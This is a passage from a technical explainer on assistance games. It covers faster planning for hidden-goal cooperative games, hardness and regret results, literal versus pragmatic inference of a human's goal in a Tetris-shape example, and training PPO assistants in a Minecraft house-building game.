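Malik and colleagues showed that a planner can skip almost all of these rules without making the resulting plan any worse. Their method modifies *value iteration*, which builds plans backwards from the last step. A plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ consists of the assistant's current action $a^R$ and a table $v$ that gives the plan to follow after each possible human action. For every plan, the algorithm stores $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$, the expected reward from following $\sigma$ in state $s$ under goal $\theta$.

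By the time the algorithm evaluates a plan, it has already fixed the assistant's response to every human action. The human knows $\theta$, so her best action is whichever one leads to the most reward under that goal. The modified update finds it directly:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \max_{a^H} \Big[\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta) \Big]$$

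(Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which moves it outside the maximum.)

To see why this is safe, write $Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$ for the expression in brackets. Given the assistant's plan, a rule $\delta$ is worth $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s, \delta(\theta); \theta)$. Each term depends on what the rule prescribes for one goal and on nothing else in the rule, so the planner can choose the best action for each goal separately:

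$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s, \delta(\theta); \theta) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$$

With 10 goals and 4 actions, choosing the best action for each goal separately requires comparing 40 values, instead of 1,048,576 rules that each assign an action to every goal. This works only if the human knows the goal. Someone who couldn't tell two goals apart would have to use the same action for both, so the actions for those goals could no longer be chosen separately.

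In the hut and hall example, suppose the helper waits while the builder lays a block, then lays one itself. Each right block earns +1 and each wrong one −1, with no discounting. One plan is to follow the builder's lead, extending the row if the builder extends it and working on the hut's side wall if the builder turns. Under this plan, a hall-builder gets 2 by extending and −2 by turning, and a hut-builder gets the reverse. The builder picks the better move for their goal, so the algorithm stores 2 for each goal. Another plan is to work on the side wall whatever the builder does. That is worth 0 to a hall-builder and 2 to a hut-builder. If the probability of a hall is 30%, it averages 1.4, compared with 2 for following the builder's lead.

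Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update still finds an optimal pair of policies and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. In the example with 10 goals, the planner again has 4 options per step.

The same idea works for people who make mistakes, whereas the original reduction gives the assistant an optimal policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the human might take:

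$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_\sigma(s, \cdot\,; \theta)\big)\; Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$$

Any human model that depends only on the $Q$ values will work, including the Boltzmann-rational model. That model's $Q$ values earlier described a person working alone, but here they account for what the assistant will do next, so the modelled human still adapts to the assistant.

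The optimality proof relies on the maximum, however, and when the human can make mistakes, a helper that responds better to them can lower the team's average reward. Take a hall-builder with $\beta = 1$ and a helper that follows the builder's lead. Extending is worth 2 and turning is worth −2, so the builder turns by mistake about 2% of the time, and the average reward is 1.93. If the helper would instead make up for a mistaken turn by extending the row itself, turning is worth 0, the builder turns 12% of the time, and the average falls to 1.76. Value iteration saves work by discarding any follow-up plan that another one matches or beats under every goal, so with a Boltzmann human it could discard one that belongs to the best overall plan.

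### The gain in practice

Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration on kitchen games with two ingredients. Each player could prepare either ingredient or do nothing, so each had three actions.

| Recipes | Options per step, standard update | Time, standard update | Time, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
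| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified update has three options per step in every row. With three recipes, it was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. The theorem gives a factor of 27 for one step, but the speedup compounds over the length of the plan. Adding a third recipe made the standard method nearly 90 times slower.

The update also helped approximate planners. One was point-based value iteration, which keeps only the plans that are best at a sample of beliefs. With a limit of one hour per game, the standard version found a plan with a value of zero for five ingredients, while the modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven. The researchers also adapted a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones more. With four recipes and four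 ingredients, 30,000 simulations gave an average value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it, although results varied widely between runs.

### What remains exponential

The modified update removes the human's rules from the list of options but doesn't reduce the number of plans the assistant could follow. If the human and the assistant each have 4 actions, a three-step plan requires 21 choices: 1 for the first step, 4 for the second and 16 for the third. That makes $4^{21}$ plans, or more than four trillion, before the algorithm discards any.

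In the experiments, adding ingredients, which gives both players more actions, slowed the exact method much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients instead of two, the modified version took five seconds, while the standard one did not finish within two hours. In a second task, a person and a Mars rover took turns collecting rocks on a grid of 25 squares. Tree search with the modified update found a policy within two hours when each could move two squares per turn.

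Lazarski and Fisac therefore consider planning over beliefs still too slow for an assistant that has to respond while someone is working. They describe a class of games that can be solved in time proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A^H| \times |A^R|$, which is 160 in the running example. In these games, the human can indicate each goal with a different action without hindering the task, and the assistant knows the goal after one step. Their block-building example has two goals and two relevant actions. But if every goal needs its own action, the class excludes any game with more goals than human actions, such as one with 10 goals and 4 human actions.

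### An assistant that only makes suggestions

Some of the difficulty remains even if the human follows a fixed policy. Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

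Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and one condition, picked at random, is the human's hidden goal. The human and the assistant take turns setting variables, with the human choosing at random, and earn a reward of 1 if the hidden condition holds at the end. The assistant can guarantee this reward only if it can satisfy *every* condition whatever the human does, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The assistant learns nothing about the goal from the human's moves until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones.

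Fern and Tadepalli then studied a much less intrusive assistant, which only suggests the human's next action. The human accepts any suggestion that suits the goal, which earns a reward of 1, and ignores any other suggestion without penalty. Software that offers shortcuts to folders works roughly like this. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment involves chance.

A simple greedy policy nevertheless does almost as well as possible. It keeps a list of the goals that the human's actions haven't ruled out, and suggests the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Every rejected suggestion at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list:

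- If the suggestion suited at least half of this probability, the rejection rules out all the goals it suited.
- If it suited less than half, then so does the action the human takes instead, because the assistant suggested the action that suited the most. Only goals which that action suits can stay on the list.

After $n$ rejections, the list has a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal is always on the list, so if its prior probability is $p$, there can be at most $\log_2(1/p)$ rejections. However long the task lasts, the assistant makes at most 3 unwelcome suggestions with 10 equally likely goals, and at most 19 with a million. The average number of rejections is at most the *entropy* of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is $\log_2 |\Theta|$ when all goals are equally likely. Fern and Tadepalli construct a problem in which any assistant averages at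 least half of $\log_2 |\Theta|$ rejections, so no policy can improve greatly on this bound in every case.

The hardness result and the guarantee are compatible because they concern different amounts of reward. In the hard cases that Fern and Tadepalli construct, the human accepts every suggestion except possibly the last, so all the computation is spent deciding whether the assistant can avoid that one rejection.

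The guarantee depends on suggestions being harmless. It doesn't cover a helper that lays blocks itself, since the builder then has to remove the wrong ones. Fern and Tadepalli have no similar bound for general hidden-goal MDPs. The guarantee also assumes that the human never takes an action that doesn't suit the goal, because one slip could permanently remove the true goal from the list. For the wider class of problems, Fern and colleagues use Bayesian beliefs and similar short-sighted rules, sometimes with a limited search. In their experiments, the search improved performance slightly but took significantly more computation.

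### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

An optimal pair of policies is useful only if both players follow the same pair, and several pairs may be equally good. For example, two people can agree that a raised hand means "stop" or that it means "go". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem for later work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address it by having the human and the assistant learn over $T$ rounds of the one-exchange game described earlier. The human's goal can change from round to round. The assistant sees the reward after each round but never sees the goal.

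They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the players earned with a share $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of goals:

$$\text{Regret}_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

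With 10 goals and 4 actions each for the human and the assistant, there are $4^{10}$ tables from goals to human actions and $4^4$ from human actions to responses, which makes 268,435,456 pairs. The first step in reducing this number, which Malik and colleagues used, is to fix the assistant's table and compute the human's best action for each goal. This is easy to compute, so only the assistant's 256 tables need to be searched.

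That number is still exponential in the number of human actions. The second step treats the assistant's table as a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the assistant's response, and the human picks whichever item is best for the current goal. Adding an item to a long menu helps no more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu, a property called *submodularity*. Known algorithms use this property to find, in polynomial time, a menu with at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best menu's value.

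Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into separate learning algorithms for the human and the assistant. The human's algorithm computes a policy for each player from the goals seen so far, and the human follows their own. The assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action. It may have to relearn its responses whenever the human's policy changes, so the human's algorithm changes policy rarely and the assistant's adapts quickly. Together they earn at least 63% of the best joint reward, minus a regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. For example, if the best pair of policies would average 0.8 per round, the guaranteed average approaches about 0.51.

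Reducing the average shortfall can take a long time, since halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. With 4 actions each, the bound on total shortfall over $T$ rounds is $16\,T^{3/4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, which guarantees nothing until after 65,536 rounds.

The players can do better if they agree on a code in advance. When the human's policy changes, the human plays a prearranged random sequence of actions as a signal, then spells out the assistant's new table. For a million rounds with 4 actions each, the signal takes 20 rounds and the table takes 4. Regret then grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds. It is not known whether the players can achieve this rate without a shared code.

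The 63% share is also the most that an efficient algorithm can guarantee, under a standard assumption. The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose $k$ sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Each element becomes a goal, and each set becomes a response that earns 1 for the goals it contains and 0 for all others. The human has $k$ actions that serve only as signals, so the assistant can use at most $k$ different responses, and finding the best policies means finding the best $k$ sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard.

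For the learning game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with a better share would imply RP = NP. Randomised algorithms could then quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe. In the single-round version, finding the best table of responses is NP-hard even with a known prior, so no better update could make exact planning fast in general.

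The positive result applies to a narrow setting. The sets of goals and actions must be finite, and the running time grows with the number of goals, so the method is impractical for a game with $10^{400}$ goals. Each round consists of one action and one response, whereas a builder pursues the same goal for hundreds of steps. The sequence of goals must also not depend on the players' behavior. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with 4 human actions the players cannot avoid an average loss of at least 0.3 per round, however long they learn.

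The human must also follow the prescribed algorithm, recomputing a joint policy from every past goal and changing it only rarely. Real people don't do this. If someone sticks to a fixed habit instead, the assistant's half of the algorithm still learns to respond about as well as the best fixed table of responses for that habit. But the habit may be a poor one, such as using the same action for goals that need different help.

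## What a human action reveals about the goal

What a helper learns from a builder's move depends partly on why it assumes the builder chose that move. A helper using a *literal* reading assumes the builder chose it for its effect on the building, as if working alone. With a *pragmatic* reading, the helper assumes the builder knows it is being watched and chose the move partly to inform the helper. Researchers call this *pedagogic* behaviour. Both readings use Bayes' rule but with different models of the human, so a helper can draw opposite conclusions from the same block depending on which reading it uses.

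### A square or an L

Lazarski and Fisac show this with two shapes from the video game Tetris. The human wants either a two-by-two square or an L, a column of three blocks with a fourth beside the bottom one. Two blocks are already stacked, which suits both shapes. The human adds a third block at the side or on top. The assistant sees where it went and adds the last block, again at the side or on top.

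A square needs both new blocks at the side. An L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1, so the two players share these rewards:

| Human's block | Assistant's block | Reward if the goal is a square | Reward if the goal is an L |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

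Let $b$ be the probability that the assistant gives to the square before the human moves. A literal assistant imagines a perfectly rational human working alone. If that human wanted a square, they would certainly choose the side. If they wanted an L, they could start with either block, so they would choose the side half the time. After a side block, the assistant's belief in the square is therefore

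$$\frac{1 \times b}{1 \times b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is 1/3. The assistant expects $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.67$ from the side and $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.33$ from the top, so it puts its block on top and completes an L. If the human starts on top instead, the assistant rules out the square, puts its block at the side and again completes an L. A human who wants a square therefore gets an L either way. This happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3, because the belief after a side block is still below one half.

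The human can't fix this by being more careful. With $\beta = 1$ in the Boltzmann model, and values of +1 and −1 for the human's own block, a side block raises the robot's belief in the square from 0.2 to 0.31. If the human were perfectly rational, it would rise only to 0.33. Lazarski's *One Step to Alignment* (2026), a thesis on the same result, describes this as a hard bound on what the robot can infer, however rational the human is.

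The ceiling exists because several moves can be tied for best. Suppose $k$ moves are tied for best under the true goal and $m$ under its only rival, and the human makes a move that is among the best for both. The literal belief in the true goal can then rise from $b$ to at most $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. Here $k = 1$ and $m = 2$. If $k$ and $m$ are equal, the move does not change the belief.

### Four levels of reasoning

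To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac build up a chain in which each player reasons about the one before:

1. The *solitary human* ignores the assistant. This human chooses the side for a square and either position for an L.
2. The *literal assistant* takes the human to be solitary, updates its belief as above, and responds. Its responses are Boltzmann-rational, with their own rationality $\beta_R$.
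3. The *teaching human* works out how the literal assistant would respond to each move, and chooses the move with the best joint result.
4. The *pragmatic assistant* takes the human to be a teaching human and updates its belief accordingly.

The third step breaks the tie. Take $b = 0.2$ and $\beta_R = 1$. After a side block, the literal assistant prefers the top by 0.67, so it chooses the side with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.67}) \approx 0.34$. After a top block, it is certain of the L and prefers the side by 2, so it puts a second block on top, by mistake, with probability $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$. The teaching human can therefore expect these rewards:

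| Goal | Human chooses side | Human chooses top |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The side is still better for a square, but the top is now better for an L because the literal assistant is less likely to make a mistake after a top block. A perfectly rational teaching human thus chooses the side only when the goal is a square. When the pragmatic assistant sees a side block, it becomes certain that the goal is a square and completes it. This works for any $b$ above zero, including 0.01.

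Certainty does require a perfectly rational human, though. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta_R = 1$, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give the following beliefs in the square after a side block, where $\beta_H$ is the human's rationality:

| $\beta_H$ | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

With a fairly careless human, the pragmatic reading gains almost nothing.

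The result also depends on the teaching human expecting the literal assistant to make mistakes. If the literal assistant always chose its better move, it would complete an L whatever the human did. Both of the human's moves would then be worth 0 if the human wanted a square and 2 if the human wanted an L, so the human would have no reason to prefer either. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when $b$ is below 1/3, the human's preference shrinks exponentially as $\beta_R$ grows. For the pragmatic assistant to favour the square after a side block, $\beta_H$ must be about 2.7 when $\beta_R = 1$, and about 20 when $\beta_R = 5$. A designer therefore has to choose $\beta_R$ carefully, even though the literal assistant is imaginary.

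### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac's theorem covers the quickly solvable games mentioned earlier and has two conditions. First, no action can be a best choice for the teaching human under two different goals, so each goal has its own signalling action. Second, after the signal, the team must still be able to earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal all along. They call a game that meets both conditions *action-separable*.

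In such a game, the teaching human and the pragmatic assistant are an optimal pair if both are perfectly rational. The human's first action identifies the goal without reducing the reward, so the two earn as much as a team that knew the goal from the start. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so further rounds of reasoning, starting with the human reasoning about the pragmatic assistant, are unnecessary.

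The two-shape game qualifies because a side block signals the square, a top block signals the L, and the team can still earn the full 2 in both cases.

Their algorithm, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*, checks the conditions as it runs. For each human action, it computes the literal assistant's belief and noisy response, then uses these to compute the action's value to a teaching human under each goal. It then assigns each goal its best action or actions. If one of these is already assigned to another goal, or would reduce the team's reward, the algorithm reports that the game is not action-separable and stops. Otherwise it returns a table of signals, which the assistant uses as a codebook.

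The algorithm stops if two possible goals share a signal. Suppose the side were also the teaching human's best choice for a third shape, and the prior probabilities were 0.2 for the square, 0.1 for the third shape and 0.7 for the L. A side block would rule out the L but leave the square at 2/3 and the third shape at 1/3. A later move might settle which shape is the goal, but the algorithm doesn't use this partial information. Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases, and a version of the algorithm that works over several steps, to future work.

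### Signals that cost something

The action that most clearly reveals a person's goal is often not the best one for the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with the paperclips and staples mentioned earlier. The human's preference for paperclips is $\theta$, and making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earns a reward of $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

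Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a slight preference for staples. Someone working alone makes two staples, which earns 1.02, while one of each would earn 1. But a literal robot that sees two staples infers only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

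In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever that earns more in total. For someone who leans towards staples, this means

$$1 + 50 > 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta), \quad\text{or}\quad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, the range extends up to about 0.554. A human acting alone makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. This game isn't action-separable, because there are infinitely many values of $\theta$ and only three human actions, and some of the signals reduce the immediate reward, but teaching still increases the total reward.

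Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a longer lesson, in which a human steers a robot across a grid and the robot infers where the rewards are, then has to collect them on its own. A human who only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. An instructive human also visited a second area of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations, even though it assumed the human was only maximising reward, not teaching. It did best when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that assumed a perfect one again had the problem with ties, because it could not tell apart the many reward functions that share a best path.

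In longer tasks, the human can also signal by what they don't do. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a cook who wants soup while the robot expects a salad. The cook waits for one turn. A literal robot still expects salad, but a pragmatic one infers that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic robot and a teaching cook made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a cook who ignored what the robot might infer. With $\beta = 1$, the figures were 29% and 24%. The cooks in these tests were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. Malik and colleagues made larger kitchen games solvable with a faster planning update, and also found solutions in which the human chooses a move that is worse for the meal because it signals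 the goal better.

Fisac and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which the human's choices and the robot's interpretation fit each other, instead of building a chain from a solitary human. There can be several equilibria, as with the raised hand that could mean "stop" or "go". Starting the chain from a solitary human is one way to choose among them, because it favours the signals closest to what people would do anyway. In the two-shape game, it finds the sensible code. Under the reverse code, someone who wanted a square would have to begin by putting a block in the wrong place.

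### Whether people teach

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the rest, the teaching group, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. On the trials where the route could distinguish the goal from its neighbours, the teaching group took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others.

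In a second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. People who were only doing the task took efficient paths. Those who were teaching wandered over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They averaged 1.38 returns per round to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, recovered the rewards better from the teaching group.

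Ho and colleagues told their participants to teach, but Kumar and Steyvers (2023) gave no such instruction in *Help me help you*. They paired up 160 people to rearrange coloured blocks, and gave one member of each pair a secret goal out of 48 possible ones. In one layout, two moves each bring the real goal one step closer, but moving a blue block directly to its destination fits 6 goals, while moving a green block off a blue one fits 12. When people's first moves advanced the goal, those moves ruled out more of the alternatives than randomly chosen useful moves would have ($p = 0.002$). Their helpers were still cautious and passed on over 40% of their first turns, which seems reasonable if even an informative move leaves half a dozen goals open. However, both players were human, and people may well teach a machine differently or not at all.

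### When the human isn't teaching

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong by assuming that a person is teaching when they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches someone take the pavement. A teacher who was happy for the robot to walk on the grass would have walked there to show that it was allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden. But someone who wasn't teaching might have taken the pavement for no particular reason.

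They prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Write $U$ for the average reward of a pair, $H_0$ and $H_2$ for the solitary and teaching human, and $R_1$ and $R_3$ for the literal and pragmatic assistant. Then

$$U(H_2, R_3) \;\ge\; U(H_2, R_1) \;\ge\; U(H_0, R_1) \;\ge\; U(H_0, R_3).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each assistant is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a solitary human does. So in any game where the two players share a reward, reading a teaching human literally is at least as good as reading a solitary human pragmatically.

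In the two-shape game with $b = 0.2$, and with assistants that always make what they take to be the better move, the four values are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The loss comes from solitary humans who want an L and happen to start with the side block. The pragmatic assistant then completes a square. If a share $t$ of people teach, the pragmatic assistant does better on average only when

$$t > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

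This is 50% for $b = 0.2$ and 98% for $b = 0.01$. Above $b = 1/3$, the two assistants make the same moves. The pragmatic reading is thus riskiest when the human's goal is one that the assistant had thought very unlikely, which is also when its potential benefit is greatest.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. The robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly.

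The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem came from how real teachers differ from the model. The teaching model described only 70% of the real teachers better than the literal model did, so the others apparently weren't teaching much. Simulating this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy by ten percentage points to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

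Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot with a more accurate human model, a mixture of literal and teaching behaviour. This model predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's guesses about the goal did not improve. They show that a better predictor can even be worse at inference. In their counterexample, one model predicts better because it gives a higher probability to an action that occurs under only one goal. This doesn't help with inference, because that action already identifies the goal. The same model gives an ambiguous action equal probability under both goals, so a robot using it learns nothing from that action, whereas a robot using the poorer predictor learns something.

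This is a serious objection to assuming that people teach, although it rests on one set of demonstrations and one model of teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a responsive assistant leaves the human more control. With $b = 0.2$ and a literal assistant, nothing the human does can produce a square. With a pragmatic assistant, the human can get either shape by choosing the right first block, so someone who wants an L and gets a square could have avoided it.

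The reply is convincing for a human who knows the code. Someone who doesn't know that a side block means "square" has the control but can't use it, and the two-shape game ends before they can notice and correct the mistake. Lazarski and Fisac test their method only by computing beliefs and responses in that small game, using a model instead of a real person, so they have no evidence on how often real people would choose the right block.

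## A Minecraft building game with an unknown blueprint

Lazarski and Fisac's builder wants one of two shapes, so the assistant can compute a belief for each. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with far too many possible goals to list, where an assistant could still learn something useful by watching the human. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help.

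The game is played on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a block type, which gives 11,000 options, and breaking adds another 1,100. Laidlaw and colleagues put the total at over 20,000 actions, which seems to include handing a block to the other player, a pointless action here because both players have unlimited blocks. Only a small share of the actions is possible at any moment, since players have limited reach and can't break air.

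Unlimited blocks make the assistant's job harder. In another version of the game, players have to collect materials from one side of the grid, so an assistant can help by fetching them even if it knows nothing about the house.

An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps and ends early if the house is complete. Human players see the blueprint as a transparent overlay. They can't talk to the assistant, which has to rely on what they build and break. The assistant's input includes which player last changed each cell, so an empty cell can still show that the human broke a block there.

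### Scoring progress towards the blueprint

Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the *edit distance* between the world and the blueprint: the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state $s$ into the goal $\theta$. If the players' actions lead to state $s'$, both receive

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta).$$

The reward is the distance before the actions minus the distance after them. (The paper prints the two terms in the reverse order, which would punish correct work and contradict its own text.) If both players do something useful in the same step, the reward is 2.

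Without discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, because the distances in between cancel. The total doesn't depend on who did the work or how many actions it took. If the assistant places a wrong block and the human breaks it, the rewards of −1 and +1 cancel, even though the human has wasted an action.

That wasted action matters only because it delays other work or leaves that work undone when time runs out. Laidlaw and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in training. An assistant can therefore raise the score by helping to build the house sooner or to build more of it, but the score doesn't directly measure how much work the assistant saves the human. The researchers count the human's placements and removals separately.

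### What $10^{400}$ goals means

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that the game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in the earlier assistance games they cite. They don't mention the simulated home of Puig and colleagues, which had 661. They don't derive their estimate, but a rough count can produce a number of that size. A house must leave a one-cell gap on every side of the grid, so it must fit in 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells. If each of these could hold any of the ten block types, there would be $10^{576}$ different grids. Choosing freely in only 400 of them would give $10^{400}$.

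No assistant can store a separate probability for each of so many goals, or plan for them one at a time as QMDP does. But the goals aren't equally likely, because almost all of the grids would be random jumbles of blocks that nobody would want to build, and the game never uses those as blueprints.

The actual blueprints come from a far smaller collection of 2,586 Minecraft houses. Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019, *CraftAssist*) asked crowd workers to build a house within 30 minutes, with unlimited materials and no further guidance, and recorded every action. Many of the houses were too large for the grid, so Laidlaw and colleagues shrank those up to twice the permitted dimensions and presumably left out the rest. They split the houses into a training set and a test set, and drew each episode's blueprint from one or the other.

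Identifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely goals takes about 1,329 yes-or-no answers, since $\log_2(10^{400}) \approx 1{,}329$, while identifying one of 2,586 houses takes at most 12. An assistant that had memorised the training houses could in principle recognise the right one from a few well-chosen clues, then build the rest from memory. Memorisation wouldn't help with a new house, so the results on the test set are the ones that matter.

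To help with a new house, the assistant must rely on what houses have in common. Crowd workers labeled parts such as walls and roofs in 2,050 of the houses that Gray and colleagues released. Chen, Guo and colleagues, from the same group, trained a model on people's building sequences to continue a partly built house in a humanlike way (*Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset*, 2019). They found that learning the order in which people place blocks made such models more effective. *Neural Abstructions* (2021) adapts this model to generate a named part of a house, such as a foundation, wall or roof.

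The choice of materials is predictable too. *Translating a Visual LEGO Manual to a Machine-Executable Plan* (2022), which also uses the 3D-Craft houses, reports that some block types are much more common than others.

Regularities like these let an assistant infer a lot from a few blocks. Once the human has outlined a rectangle, the assistant can expect walls along it and a floor inside. In one of the videos from Laidlaw and colleagues, a person starts a roof and then works on another part of the house while the assistant continues the roof. But the test doesn't show how well this would work with very different buildings, because the training and test houses come from the same collection.

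### Training an assistant with PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model that imitates recorded players, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to look for the assistant's best response to it. PPO trains a neural network that turns the assistant's observations directly into action probabilities, without simulating possible futures or calculating a belief about the goal. Over many episodes, PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than a learned estimate. The *recurrent* version of the network also has a memory of earlier steps.

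PPO did very badly with a hidden blueprint and a human model as its partner, although it can build well. When the researchers gave it the blueprint and trained it to build alone, it completed an average of 96% of a house within five minutes and all of it within 20. Real people completed 42% and 95% in the same times.

The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 episodes with houses from the test set. Each PPO row below adds a change to the one above it:

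| Assistant | House completed | Human model's placements and removals | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for placing blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

AssistanceZero built 27% in the same test. Even the best PPO assistant saved the human model only nine actions out of 200.

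Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward is so noisy. Part of the noise comes from the human model, because both players receive the same reward. If the assistant wanders off just before the human places three correct blocks, PPO reinforces wandering off. Such coincidences average out only over many episodes.

The hidden goal adds more noise, because a sensible guess can still be wrong. Suppose a placement has a 60% chance of being correct. It earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, so it is worth making, but it lowers the reward four times in ten. The reward has a standard deviation of about 1, so PPO would need roughly 100 tries in similar situations to distinguish an average of 0.2 from the zero from doing nothing. If the human's actions and later events raise the standard deviation to 3, PPO would need about 900 tries.

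At the start of training, the assistant acts more or less at random. Even if it chooses an empty cell that the blueprint fills, it has only a one in nine chance of picking the right type of block. The clearest pattern in its early experience is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose reward, so it learns to do little or nothing. After that it rarely places a block, so it has few chances to learn when placing one would increase its reward.

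PPO did slightly better without memory, which surprised the researchers. An assistant should need the history of play to infer a hidden goal. One possible reason is that the input shows who last changed each cell, so even an assistant without memory can see some of the history. Memory also helps only if the network learns to use it during training, and the noisy reward gave PPO little to learn from.

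### Attempts to rescue PPO

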